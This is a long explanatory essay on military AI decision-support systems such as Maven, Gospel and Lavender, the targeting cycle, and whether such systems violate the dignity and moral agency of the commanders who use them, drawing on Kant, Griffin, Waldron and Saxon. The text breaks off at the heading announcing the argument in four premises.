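# Human dignity and moral agency in military decision-support systems

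## How decision-support systems enter a targeting decision

A military decision-support system is software that gathers, analyses or presents information, or recommends actions, to people who keep the formal power to decide. Current systems use artificial intelligence (AI) to search drone video, satellite images, intelligence reports and other data for possible targets. Ukraine, Israel and the United States have all used such systems in recent wars. Most of the controversy concerns the people under attack, above all civilians killed because a target was misidentified. Some scholars also object on behalf of the person who approves the attack. They hold that human dignity includes the capacity to make moral choices and answer for them, and that someone who does little more than approve a machine's output has lost the use of that capacity. Whether they are right depends partly on what the software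 does and what it leaves for people to decide.

### Kinds of system

In *Beyond Targeting*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) found no agreed definition of decision-support systems and settled on six functions. The software takes in many kinds of data, generates information suited to a user's job, lets users build their own displays, automates steps in carrying out a decision, gives many users shared knowledge, and connects directly to existing systems.

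A simpler division matters more for moral purposes. An *information system* supplies facts, estimates or classifications and leaves open what to do about them. A *recommendation system* proposes a decision, such as attacking a given target or treating an attack as lawful. Among Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's examples, software that shows an air-defence operator which airborne objects might be threats supplies information, while software that prioritises threats to engage for an officer in charge of artillery, and suggests which units should engage them, makes recommendations. One product often does both on the same screen, and some outputs are hard to classify. A list of houses ranked by military importance does not explicitly recommend any action, but it is in effect a recommendation to a reader who has time for only the first ten.

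The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, distinguishes decision-support systems from *autonomous weapons*. Its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI defines autonomous weapons as systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. With a decision-support system, a human makes a decision between the system's output and the use of force. Nadibaidze's *Do AI Decision Support Systems 'Support' Humans in Military Decision-Making* explains that this formal human presence has kept decision support off the agenda of the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. In remarks published by Task & Purpose, David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general who planned the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, similarly distinguishes between AI that supports the "kill chain" (the sequence from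 detecting a target to destroying it) and AI that controls it.

In practice, decision support can come very close to automated targeting. Representatives of Palantir, an American data company, told the defence publisher Janes about software that needs a person only to approve the target and then links sensor to weapon by itself. In an example from Rozouvan in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, the software sends a message to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only has to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. This is still decision support because the missile is not released unless the pilot acts, but the pilot's part in the decision is reduced to that one act.

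The best documented system is Palantir's Maven Smart System, the main product of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, distinguishes the project's computer-vision models, which detect objects in images and video, from the Smart System, which combines the data feeds in a single display. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a Washington think tank, by 2026 users could see labelled possible targets on a live map, compare a ranked list of aircraft and other assets able to strike them, order the strike and watch its effects. Large language models let users query the data and receive proposed courses of action, so Maven both provides information and makes recommendations. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that a senior Pentagon official put the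 number of users at over 100,000 in September 2026, twice the number in January. Israel's forces have used two systems in Gaza, Gospel and Lavender, which press investigations described as marking buildings and individual people respectively. Nadibaidze notes that the designers may have intended both as databases for intelligence analysts, although personnel reportedly used them to validate targets.

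### The targeting cycle

Targeting means choosing what to attack and matching a response to it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US doctrine manual on targeting, divides the process into six phases, which may overlap and repeat. NATO follows much the same cycle. Staffs use *deliberate* targeting for targets they know about in advance and *dynamic* targeting for those that come up during operations, usually within the current 24 hours. The same general standards apply to both, but in dynamic targeting the staff may know less about a target before the attack.

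The targeting cycle begins with the **commander's objectives, targeting guidance and intent**. The joint force commander, who leads the forces of several services in one operation, decides what the operation should achieve, which kinds of target come first, how personnel must identify them and who else may validate a target. Software can help less here than at any other stage. A former chief technology officer for Maven has said that language models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions. That might inform the guidance, but the commander and the political leaders above the commander have to set the aims.

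In **target development and prioritisation**, analysts study the enemy's forces as a set of connected systems, such as air defence or fuel supply, and look for the parts whose loss would serve the commander's aims. They build a folder of evidence on each candidate. Staff then check the candidates and place them on target lists, while a separate no-strike list records what forces may not attack. AI has changed this phase the most. Computer-vision models pick out possible targets in satellite or drone video and put a yellow box around each on the user's screen, and language models search thousands of these detections for patterns over time. Analysts remain responsible for validating the labels, though CSIS says Maven makes this quick. They have to decide whether each label is correct and whether the object is worth attacking at all.

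During **capabilities analysis**, staff work out which weapons or other means would produce the intended effect on the target. They also estimate the harm to civilians nearby. The US military had software for modelling this harm long before Maven. Maven adds a ranking of the available assets by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike.

The next step is the **commander's decision and force assignment**, in which a commander approves targets for attack and subordinate staffs assign forces to them. The approval is the formal decision, and Admiral Brad Cooper of the US Navy has promised that humans will always make it. But by this point software may have helped to find the target, rank the weapons and estimate the civilian harm, so the commander judges a case that other people and machines have already put together.

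During **mission planning and force execution**, units carry out the commander's decision. Aircrews and other operators plan the details and, if the target is dynamic, find it, fix its position, track it and engage it. Software can write the orders in the right format, transmit them and keep information about the target up to date. The operators decide whether what they see still matches what the commander approved.

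The last step is **combat assessment**, in which staff judge whether the attack worked and whether to repeat it. Maven lets them watch the result through the same sensor feeds. Their conclusions shape the next guidance and target lists, so an error missed here can become an assumption in a later attack.

### The people in the process

*Targeting personnel* are the analysts, legal advisers, operators and commanders who take part in deciding on an attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give each a separate charge:

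- The intelligence staff set priorities for collecting information, analyse it and validate the results.
- The operations staff coordinate and carry out current operations.
- Civil affairs staff advise on the protection of civilians and protected sites.
- Component commanders, who lead the air, land, sea or other parts of the force, develop targets and nominate them.
- The staff judge advocate, a military lawyer, advises on the law of war and on the rules of engagement, the force's own instructions on when it may use its weapons.

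The commander makes the decision, with advice from the legal adviser. No commander could check everything in a target folder, so commanders relied on other people's conclusions long before AI. The new systems change how many people produce those conclusions. In exercises with Maven, about 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS maintains that such gains need not reduce rigour or the quality of judgement. But the comparison it cites covers performance and staffing, and does not show how much questioning of doubtful targets was lost with the smaller staff.

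### Three legal duties

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how parties conduct armed conflict and whom they must protect. It applies to attacks that involve AI as to any others, and the ICRC stresses that humans remain legally responsible for them. Three of its duties matter most in targeting. They are set out most fully in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. Neither the United States nor Israel has ratified the Protocol, but the core of all three duties binds both countries as customary law.

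*Distinction* requires the parties to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives (Articles 48, 51 and 52). A building becomes a military objective when its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction would offer a definite military advantage at the time. If there is doubt about whether the enemy is using a house to make such a contribution, Article 52(3) requires the attacker to presume that it is not.

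Article 57 sets out the precautions required in an attack. Those who plan or decide on an attack must take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and choose weapons and tactics that avoid or minimize civilian harm. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

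*Proportionality* applies to the civilian harm that remains. Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) prohibit an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The Protocol contains no figure or formula for "excessive", so someone has to judge each case.

### The house

In a hypothetical case, a decision-support system identifies a house as an enemy commander's meeting place during fighting in a town. It gives this identification a score of 0.87 and estimates that six civilians are inside. A commander, who has a legal adviser at hand, must decide whether to attack.

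If the system is well calibrated, about 87 of every 100 houses scored 0.87 are meeting places and 13 are not. If nobody has tested it in a town like this one, the score may be much less informative. Even a reliable 0.87 concerns only the use of the house. It does not show whether the enemy commander is there now, or how much the commander's death would hurt the enemy. The estimate of six civilians is a starting point for asking whether they will have left by evening or whether a smaller bomb would spare the people in the back rooms, but it cannot settle whether their deaths would be excessive.

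The case has three versions. In all of them the commander has the same formal power, and no attack takes place without an order.

In Version A, the system only supplies information. The screen shows the house, the score, the civilian estimate, and the supporting images and reports. The staff must decide for themselves whether the house is a lawful target and whether to attack it.

In Version B, the system supplies the same information and also recommends an attack. It proposes a weapon and classes the expected civilian harm as proportionate. The commander and the legal adviser have time to examine the evidence, question the analysts and reject the recommendation.

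In **Version C**, the system recommends attacks faster than the staff can examine them. Suppose a proper examination takes half an hour and ten recommendations arrive every hour. One team can examine two an hour. The house is among the other eight, which the team must leave alone, pass to someone else or approve without a proper examination.

Real operations are now fast enough that this could happen. According to Harper, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer claimed that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran, an average of about one every four minutes, day and night. Many teams will have shared the work, and they may have prepared some of the targets long before the war, so we can't tell from the average how long anyone spent on a particular target.

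## Dignity as the capacity for moral choice and responsibility

In Version C, recommendations arrive faster than the staff can examine them, but the commander keeps full authority over every attack. Anyone who objects on the commander's behalf must therefore identify something other than authority that the commander lacks. Scholars who make this objection say it is dignity, in a fairly specific sense. *Moral agency* is the capacity to recognise moral reasons, choose in light of them and be responsible for the choice. On the *agency account of dignity*, human dignity rests on or includes moral agency.

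According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dignity*, the word mostly meant elevated rank until about 1830–1850, and only later came to mean an unearned worth that all people share. Philosophers usually credit the newer idea to Immanuel Kant, but the entry calls this attribution "the greatest dogma about dignity in philosophy" and points to earlier sources, including the seventeenth-century lawyer Samuel Pufendorf. Kant did, however, work out the classic argument connecting dignity with moral choice.

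### Kant on price and dignity

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant distinguishes what has a price from what has a dignity. A thing has a price if something equivalent could replace it. Skill and hard work have a market price because they serve people's needs, and wit has an "affective price" because people enjoy it. Things with dignity have no equivalent, and Kant's examples are keeping promises and helping others on principle, whose worth does not depend on the results.

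The argument that human beings have dignity starts from the nature of moral commands:

1. A moral command applies to people whatever they happen to want. "Do not lie if you want to keep your good name" has no force for someone who doesn't care about a good name, but "do not lie" still applies. Kant calls an unconditional command of this kind a categorical imperative.
2. If a law had a hold on people only through some interest, such as hope of reward or fear of punishment, it would bind only those who had the interest. An unconditional law cannot get its authority that way.
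3. Its authority must therefore come from the reason of the people it binds. They are subject to the law and can also regard themselves as its authors. This is what Kant means by *autonomy*. It is a long way from doing as one likes, because people can give themselves only principles that they could will everyone to follow.
4. Nothing has worth except the worth that this law assigns to it.
5. The lawmaking that assigns all other worth cannot depend on anything further for its own. It must have "an unconditioned, incomparable worth", which is to say a dignity.
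6. Every being capable of this lawmaking shares in the dignity. Kant therefore calls autonomy "the ground of the dignity" of human beings and of anything else that has reason.

The practical consequence is Kant's *formula of humanity*, which requires people to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. The word "merely" means that the formula doesn't forbid all use of other people. A passenger uses a taxi driver to get to the station, but the driver has agreed to the trip and has reasons for making it. Kant's example of a violation is a man who borrows money on a promise he knows he will break. The lender cannot share the borrower's purpose, because the borrower has hidden it.

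Step 5 is the weakest because a source of value need not have the value it confers. A panel whose votes decide which wines are excellent does not become excellent by doing so. Kant also argues more directly that each person unavoidably regards his or her own existence as an end in itself, and that every other rational being does so on the same ground, so the principle holds for all of them. But at this point in the book he only postulates the claim about other people and leaves the grounds for it to the last section. A sceptic could admit to valuing his own agency and still ask why he should value anyone else's.

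Some interpreters think the trouble comes from treating dignity as an especially large amount of value. Bader argues in *The dignity of humanity* that humanity has a status instead. To have dignity is to be the ground of membership in the domain over which moral principles must be universalisable. Roughly, it is to be what makes someone count when we ask whether a principle could hold for everyone. This reading avoids step 5. It also means that we assess a violation by asking whether the act was a permissible way to treat someone with that status, rather than how much value it destroyed and whether some benefit made up for the loss.

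Kant is less clear about whether dignity belongs to the capacity for morality or to using it well. At one point he finds "a certain sublimity" and dignity in a person who fulfils every duty, which might suggest that criminals have less dignity. But the formula of humanity protects criminals too, and Kant writes in the same passage that the dignity of humanity consists in the *capacity* to give universal law. The agency account takes this latter view from Kant, so it holds that a person who chooses badly still has full dignity.

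### Griffin's normative agency

James Griffin's *On Human Rights* (2008) keeps the link between dignity and agency without Kant's theory of self-legislation. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Griffin thinks that the idea of a natural right once drew its content from religion, and that philosophers in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries removed that content without putting anything definite in its place. He considers today's usual formula, that human rights rest on human dignity, largely empty, though not mistaken. To give it content, he proposes *normative agency*, our capacity to choose and pursue our own conception of a worthwhile life. Corrigan and Cokelet (2024), in *Normative Agency and Cross-Cultural Human Rights in East Asia*, describe this as an account of human dignity meant to ground human rights.

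Normative agency has three parts, and any one of them can fail while the others hold:

- **Autonomy** means choosing one's own path without being under the control of someone or something else. A man whose family picks his career and his wife lacks it, however rich and well educated he is.
- **Minimum provision** covers the education and information that make a choice real, and the resources to act on it. A woman who signs a contract she cannot read has chosen in a very thin sense.
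- **Liberty** means that others do not forcibly stop a person from pursuing what he or she sees as a worthwhile life. A believer who has settled on a religion with full knowledge of the alternatives lacks liberty if the police close every place of worship.

Griffin's view differs from Kant's in two ways that matter here. The first concerns outside conditions. Kant writes that a good will would keep its full worth even if it had no means of carrying out its aims. Griffin asks whether people have what they need to choose and act, so his account is easier to apply to institutions, which can provide or withhold those conditions.

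Griffin and Kant also differ on what the agent chooses. Griffin's agent chooses a way of life, whereas Kant's is capable of moral law. In later works Kant called the capacity to set and pursue ends "humanity" and the capacity to give ourselves moral laws and be accountable for following them "personality". Someone can have a great deal of room for one and little for the other. An official might be free to choose a home, a religion and a career, but spend the working day signing decisions about other people's lives that somebody else has made. Griffin's three conditions may all be met well enough in the official's life as a whole. Any serious complaint would concern moral agency in particular, and would draw on Kant for why moral choice matters and on Griffin for the conditions of a real choice.

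### Other accounts of dignity

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 refers to the "inherent dignity" of all members of the human family. This is dignity as **equal inherent worth**, and it is compatible with the agency account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two questions that writers on dignity often conflate: what dignity is, and what it is about people that gives it to them. Equal inherent worth answers the first question, and moral agency is one possible answer to the second, along with membership of the human species, the capacity to feel, creation in the image of God, and the capacity for empathy and care. People who hold the agency account therefore disagree with those who think some other feature alone gives people dignity, and not with those who believe in inherent worth.

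Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, argues in *Dignity, Rank, and Rights* (2012) that dignity still means high rank, which societies once reserved for nobles and have since extended to everyone. On this view, ordinary citizens now have something like the standing of a lord, defined by their legal rights. Waldron calls law the "natural habitat" of dignity and sees no need to base dignity on a special inner value. Critics reply that people appeal to dignity as readily in moral and political arguments as in legal ones. Waldron's account also leaves open what the rank is for. It can include the right to make decisions and answer for them, but only if law or custom grants that right.

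Dignity can also mean **social standing or self-respect**. The philosopher Suzy Killmister's 2020 theory distinguishes personal, social and status dignity. People have *personal* dignity when they hold themselves to standards they would find it debasing to violate, and *social* dignity when their community holds them to such standards. *Status* dignity comes from belonging to a category, such as "human", whose members command respectful treatment. People have a claim to esteem when they meet the relevant standards, and can lose it by failing them.

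These accounts lead to different judgments of the same case. Suppose a hospital dismisses a nurse who refuses to falsify patients' records, and the town believes the hospital's version of events. The nurse has lost social standing but may have gained self-respect. The nurse's moral agency is intact, and refusing was an unusually full use of it. Now suppose another nurse signs whatever records a supervisor puts on the desk, earns a promotion and feels proud of it. That nurse's rank and reputation have not suffered, and only the agency account gives us a direct reason to ask whether something is wrong. So whether people feel respected or humiliated is poor evidence of whether they have room to use their moral agency.

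### Does the word add anything?

The bioethicist Ruth Macklin made the best-known objection to the concept of dignity in a 2003 *British Medical Journal* editorial, writing that dignity "is a useless concept" that means no more than respect for persons or their autonomy. An essay in the President's Council on Bioethics' *Human Dignity and Bioethics* explains the objection more fully. On this view, people at worst use "dignity" as a slogan when they have no argument. In other cases, the word restates a clearer principle. For example, people who ask for dignity at the end of life want patients to control decisions about life-sustaining treatment, which "autonomy" already covers.

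*The death of dignity is greatly exaggerated* (2020) reviews the many replies to Macklin and finds that some attacked a claim she had not made, while others argued forcefully that dignity has functions beyond respect for autonomy. *Human Dignity as a Component of a Long-Lasting and Widespread Conceptual Construct* makes this case by arguing that if respecting people's worth were the same as respecting their autonomy, voluntary slavery and dire poverty would not in themselves violate dignity, a conclusion only some libertarians would accept. It adds that the strategy of replacing one word with another works equally well against rights, which Bentham and Marx wanted to do without.

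A defender of Macklin can answer the slavery example by saying that someone who agrees to slavery gives up all future autonomy, which is reason enough to forbid the contract. A better counterexample is the degrading treatment of patients in a permanent vegetative state. They have no autonomy, yet many people think such treatment violates their dignity. This example supports keeping the word "dignity", but it doesn't support the agency account. These patients have no moral agency either, so agency cannot explain this part of the word's meaning.

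Defenders of the agency account can best reply that "autonomy" has two meanings. In medical ethics it mainly means a patient's right to decide about their own body and care. Patients who tell their doctor to choose for them have used that right, and a doctor who agrees has respected it. For Kant, it means the capacity to hold oneself to moral principles. The official who signs other people's decisions may have asked for the arrangement and be glad of it. If we consider only the official's preferences, we have no reason to object, but we can still ask whether someone responsible for other people's lives should have stopped judging for themselves.

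Even so, "moral agency" describes what is at stake here more precisely than "dignity" does. "Dignity" adds the claim that agency has no price, so convenience or higher pay cannot simply compensate for giving it up. That claim needs its own defence, such as Kant's, and can be stated without the word. Macklin's objection therefore provides a useful test. If an argument about dignity stops being persuasive when "moral agency" replaces "dignity", it was relying on the word's prestige.

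### People with little or no moral agency

Newborns and some adults with severe cognitive disabilities or advanced dementia cannot recognise moral reasons. If dignity is simply moral agency, these people have no dignity.

Some philosophers accept a conclusion of this kind. Griffin attributes human rights only to people who function as agents, and Killmister once limited dignity to those capable of self-reflective reasoning. Neither position justifies cruelty to babies, which is wrong because it hurts them, whether or not they have dignity. But many people find it hard to believe that human dignity excludes the humans who most need protection. In a University of Oxford working paper, Eddy objects that the agency conception of human dignity is too narrow. *The Languages of Rights and of Human Rights* (2010) raises a related objection based on the case of human beings trapped in bodies that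 do not function.

British court cases show how far ordinary usage of "dignity" departs from the agency account. *Dignity as recognition respect* (Ryan, 2026) discusses Charlie Gard, Alfie Evans and Isaiah Haastrup, three infants with devastating and irreversible brain damage. Medical experts testified that the infants could not see, hear or respond meaningfully, and were unlikely to feel pain or be conscious. The courts allowed doctors to withdraw life support, partly on the ground that continued treatment would be an affront to the infants' dignity. None of the infants had moral agency, so either the judges misused the word or dignity involves more than agency.

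Someone who wants to keep the strict version could argue that babies have dignity because they will *become* moral agents, but that does not cover these three infants, or adults who will never gain the capacity. They could also argue that all these people belong to a species whose members normally have the capacity. This covers everyone, but it makes a person's dignity depend on what other members of the species can do, and so replaces agency with species membership as the basis for dignity.

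Competent adults also differ in how well they recognise moral reasons and act on them. If dignity depended on how much moral agency a person had, wise people would have more of it than foolish ones, and the word would again mean something closer to rank, as it once did. The usual answer to this problem is that everyone with enough agency to be responsible for their choices has equal dignity, and ability beyond that threshold makes no difference. This is reasonable, but it means that dignity does not simply increase with agency.

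Ryan's own solution is to stop looking for a single feature and define treating someone with dignity as showing *recognition respect*, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for giving some fact its proper weight in deciding what to do. The relevant facts include a competent adult's capacity to reason and make claims on others, and an infant's vulnerability to harm, chance of benefit and bonds with parents. This definition has the advantage of covering everybody. Its drawback, which Ryan regards as a strength, is that the rest of one's moral outlook has to determine which facts matter. Macklin could fairly ask how treating people with dignity in this sense differs from treating them rightly.

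It is safer to hold that dignity *includes* moral agency. On this weaker claim, several features may give people dignity, and moral agency is one of them in those who have it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, there is no reason to assume in advance that dignity has only one ground. Infants then keep their dignity, and competent adults still have a complaint when someone disregards their capacity for moral choice. This is enough for the objection on behalf of targeting personnel, because they are all competent adults. If agency were the whole of dignity, every demand of dignity would be a demand to respect agency. But the weaker claim allows for other demands, and it doesn't settle what should happen when respecting one person's agency conflicts with protecting another person's life.

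### If dignity cannot be lost

Many people believe that human dignity cannot be lost. *The Concept of Dignity and Its Use in End-of-Life Debates* attributes this view to Kant, for whom a person's dignity "can be neither lost nor diminished". If so, it is hard to see how software, or anything else, could affect it. The agency account of dignity adds a further difficulty, because people can lose the capacity for moral choice, for example through a head injury. It seems that we must give up either the idea that dignity is permanent or the idea that it depends on agency.

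A status can survive while others ignore what it requires. Waldron illustrates this with Rousseau's remark that man is born free but is everywhere in chains, which Jeremy Bentham dismissed as nonsense. Waldron sees no contradiction, because a person can be legally free while someone holds him as a slave, and his legal freedom is why his captor must release him. In the same way, a torturer can violate a prisoner's dignity without removing any of it. Killmister disagrees, and takes the fact that people can be degraded as strong evidence that dignity is not inherent. Whichever view is right, a wrong against someone's dignity does not always require that the person lose it.

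Three different things can happen to a person's moral agency, and each supports a different claim.

Brain injury and dementia can destroy a person's capacity for moral choice, and lack of use may weaken it, though whether this happens to people who work with decision-support systems is an empirical question. Losing the capacity supports a claim of lasting harm, because the person can no longer do something of great importance. On the strict view that dignity is nothing but agency, the person also loses their dignity. The weaker view allows that someone with dementia still has dignity on other grounds. Kant's discussion of talents is relevant to partial loss, since he writes that people who let their abilities rust fail to further humanity in their own person, though they do not attack it. This suggests a duty to keep one's moral judgement in working order, with some latitude about how.

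A person may keep the capacity for moral choice but be **prevented from using it**. The lender in Kant's example can judge as well as ever, but the borrower's lie means that this judgement has no bearing on what is really happening. Threats, withheld information and too little time to think can have a similar effect. This can be wrong without reducing anyone's dignity, so it supports the claim that dignity has been violated, which is compatible with the view that dignity is permanent.

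This claim is consistent with Kant's remark that a good will keeps its whole worth even when it can accomplish nothing. Obstructing a good will does not reduce its worth, but that does not make the obstruction permissible, just as the permanence of the prisoner's dignity does not justify the torture. In Ryan's summary of the Kantian view as Darwall interprets it, respect for persons requires us not to interfere with their agency and, less strictly, to support it.

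Most obstacles to moral choice do not violate anyone's dignity. A surgeon who anaesthetises a patient suspends the patient's agency for hours, a court that leaves someone off a jury denies that person a grave moral decision, and a traffic light takes many small decisions away from drivers. Dignity seems to be at stake when the decision is still the person's own to make and answer for. Someone left off a jury has no verdict to justify, but a juror given only thirty seconds to reach one would have a real grievance. So might a commander who has to answer for an attack without having had time to judge it.

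Lastly, others may **treat a person as if he or she lacked the capacity**. A doctor does this by discussing a competent patient's operation only with the patient's children, even if the patient interrupts and makes the decision anyway. The patient has the capacity and exercises it, so the complaint is about disrespect. Pufendorf's account of ordinary conversation, which Darwall has developed, helps explain the disrespect. Whenever we make a demand of people directly, we treat them as able to understand it and answer for what they do, and we withhold that recognition when we talk past them.

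For the agency account, the relevant cases are those in which others disregard a person's ability to judge and answer for moral matters. Embarrassment is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. *A human right to assisted dying* describes a list of dignity violations that Jonathan Mann, a physician, drew up from people's experiences. The list includes rape, a doctor's failure to make eye contact, and applauding at the wrong moment in a concert. The philosopher Adam Etinson argues that even a slap in the face, though an affront to someone's social status, need not violate human dignity.

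A claim of disrespect must also be against someone. Software has no opinion of its users, so it cannot treat them as incapable, although the people who design it or order its use can. People can therefore be prevented from exercising moral choice without being disrespected. Suppose a commander's superiors set the pace in Version C because an enemy offensive leaves no alternative, and they explain this and regret it. The commander could hardly accuse them of contempt, but would still have only a few minutes for each house.

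## The argument that a system can wrong the person who uses it

The dignity argument about military AI was originally that an autonomous weapon violates the dignity of the people it kills, even when the law would have allowed a soldier to kill them. The argument about the people who use machines developed from it and has some of the same weaknesses.

### The dignity of the target

Peter Asaro, a philosopher and a leading campaigner for a ban on autonomous weapons, argues that we demean the value of life when we let a machine take it. *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (Saxon, 2016), a doctoral thesis at Leiden University, summarises his reasoning. Asaro holds that people deserve respect before anyone deprives them of their rights and that, because death is irrevocable, those about to die deserve a valid reason for it. In his view, software only performs calculations,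 which cannot replace a human review of the case. He adds that algorithms are "locked in", whereas a person's moral views can develop.

In 2014 Christof Heyns, then the United Nations Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told a meeting of states that under human rights law a machine's decision over life and death is inherently arbitrary. He argued that the law implicitly assumes a human makes the final decision to use lethal force and makes it reasonably, and that machines cannot reason as humans do. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that even in war, enemies owe each other some recognition as persons, which a weapon that attacks by itself cannot give.

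Campaigners like the argument partly because it does not depend on how badly the weapons work. Opponents of autonomous weapons often argue that they are unlawful because they cannot tell civilians from combatants. Rosert and Sauer point out in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* that this objection no longer applies once a weapon can tell the difference, so they would put dignity first. The argument also has support outside academia. *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), on the ICRC's law and policy blog, reports that Pope Leo XIV warned in May 2026 against delegating decisions about force to machines.

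Critics such as the German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, cited in Sharkey's (2018) survey of the debate, question whether it matters to victims' dignity if a bomb comes from an autonomous weapon or a crewed aircraft. Saxon agrees with them about victims. Combatants have never had to give reasons to the people they kill, and civilians who die in a proportionate attack are unlikely to know how anyone reached the decision. Losing one's life is also different from losing one's dignity. Survivors of Treblinka told the journalist Vasily Grossman that living there was many times worse than dying there, and in 2001 the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that murder is not in itself an outrage upon personal dignity. For Saxon, how and why others treat a person matters, not whether a human or a machine does it. Many people also show no moral growth. Jakob Kellenberger, then president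 of the ICRC, observed in 2011 that programmers might make a robot behave more ethically on the battlefield than a human being.

The objection about reasons is weaker than it looks, because Asaro's claim that victims deserve a valid reason may mean only that such a reason must exist. A bomber crew can have a good reason that nobody on the ground ever hears. But a commander who launches an autonomous weapon may have a good reason too, so this reply also helps the critics. The tribunal's ruling proves less than Saxon suggests. It defined a war crime that mainly concerns the abuse of detainees, and such a definition can leave out killing simply because other crimes cover it.

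### Status and agency

Asaro argues that nobody may treat a person as a mere object or an entry in a data set (the *status claim*), and that a decision to kill must come from someone who deliberates about it and takes responsibility for it (the *agency claim*).

An attack can meet the demand for responsible deliberation without meeting the demand that people not be reduced to data, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a general spends a night studying tables of expected deaths, decides how many each district can bear, and signs the order personally. The general has deliberated responsibly but has treated the inhabitants as quantities. A frightened sentry who fires at a movement in the dark has not reduced anyone to data, but has not deliberated.

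Germany's Constitutional Court relied on the status claim in a 2006 ruling that Saxon contrasts with the tribunal's. The court struck down a law that allowed the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the state would be treating the passengers as mere objects. It did so even though a responsible human being would have made the decision, no doubt in anguish.

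Ordinary warfare poses a problem for the status claim. Gunners shell a grid reference, and the crew of an air-defence battery fire at a dot on a radar screen. If representing people as data violates their dignity, armies violated it long before AI. These cases are less of a problem for the agency claim, since the gunners and the crew at least decide to fire. But somebody also decides to launch an autonomous weapon. A defender can reply that this person never considers whether to attack the particular people the weapon selects. The same is true of someone who lays a minefield, so the agency claim may imply that some very old weapons are also wrong.

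Only the agency claim extends naturally to the user. The status claim is about protecting the people the data describe, while the agency claim also concerns the person who ought to have deliberated, so we can ask whether anything has gone wrong for that person.

### From the target to the user

Heyns raised the point at a meeting of experts in Geneva in April 2015. Saxon quotes Heyns describing moral agents as people who take a decision and assume responsibility for it, and warning of people who "cease to be moral agents". Saxon applies this to the political and military officials on whose behalf a weapon kills.

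Read literally, the remark is an exaggeration. Officials who leave a decision to a computer can still tell right from wrong, and others can hold them accountable for choosing to leave it to the computer. More plausibly, they keep their capacity for moral choice but do not act as moral agents in that particular decision, because they never consider whether these people should die.

The idea that a system can wrong its user is central to Saxon's Leiden thesis. Saxon rejects Asaro's claim about the dead and argues that "we violate the human dignity of the living" when we delegate to machines the responsibility to think about complex decisions that depend on values. The argument starts from a human need to reason. People acquire good judgement by reflecting on their own and others' experience, and some decisions in war require this judgement because strict rules do not settle them. Saxon expects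 autonomous weapons to communicate with each other and engage targets within microseconds, too fast for anyone to notice faulty reasoning and stop it. People then lose the opportunity to use their judgement and, over the years, to develop it. This limits their autonomy and so violates the dignity of those responsible for the use of force. Electronic records may show afterwards how the machine reached its result, but no person reasoned through the decision when it was made.

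Saxon therefore objects to speed more than to autonomy itself, and would leave many tasks to machines. Saxon accepts autopilots and self-driving cars because they follow "mechanical" rules, such as altitudes and speed limits. In war, Saxon wants people to make the decisions when humanity and military necessity are in tension, but does not think they are needed to gather and combine information, or in close combat, where soldiers act on instinct. By this standard, nothing is wrong with Version A of the house, in which the system supplies information and the staff do the rest.

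Saxon's argument covers both the slow loss of judgement through lack of use and the missed chance to judge a particular attack. Only the missed chance immediately gives a commander grounds for complaint, even if his or her judgement has not declined.

In a review of Saxon's later book, *Fighting Machines*, Ferl (2022) reports that it draws on Kant and treats dignity mainly as moral agency. Ferl finds it unusual for a scholar to start from soldiers, commanders and police officers instead of victims. Ferl also objects that soldiers do not always show the moral judgement Saxon ascribes to them, and asks whether those who committed inhumane acts in Vietnam would still count as moral agents. They would on the agency account, because people who choose badly still have the capacity to choose.

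### From autonomous weapons to decision support

Legal scholars have since extended the complaint to decision-support systems. They argue that an operator whose work is reduced to ticking boxes has little room for *discretionary legal judgement*, which means weighing the circumstances of a case to apply a legal standard that fixes no single answer in advance. The operator becomes a rubber stamp, much as the victim becomes a set of data. They take dignity to include the ability to be a moral agent, and think decision-support systems may hinder that ability because the systems produce many results very quickly, people tend to accept what a machine suggests, and nobody may be able to explain how the software reached its answer.

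The point about unexplained answers is the least convincing. Commanders have always depended on experienced analysts who could not fully explain their hunches. A commander who cannot see how the software arrived at 0.87 for the house can still look at the drone video, ask how old the reports are and send another aircraft to check, provided there is time. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) locates the danger in a habit of relying on numbers, which it traces to the Vietnam War. It argues that over-reliance on computational models risks displacing the contextual judgement needed for a lawful decision on proportionality. If this is right, AI has enlarged an old problem.

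Saxon's reasoning needs some changes before it applies to decision support. An autonomous weapon may act before anyone can intervene, but a person can delay acting on a recommendation. In Version C, nothing happens to the house until the commander signs, and the software could leave the recommendation on the screen all night. The commander is short of time because superiors expect ten answers an hour, so the complaint is really against those superiors. This strengthens the argument, which depends on there being someone capable of disrespect.

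In another respect, decision support is worse for its user than an autonomous weapon would be. Nobody signs for the particular people an autonomous weapon selects, but the commander in Version C does sign, and everyone else, including any court, takes the signature to mean that a responsible person has judged the case.

### The argument in four premises

The argument about users can now be stated in full:

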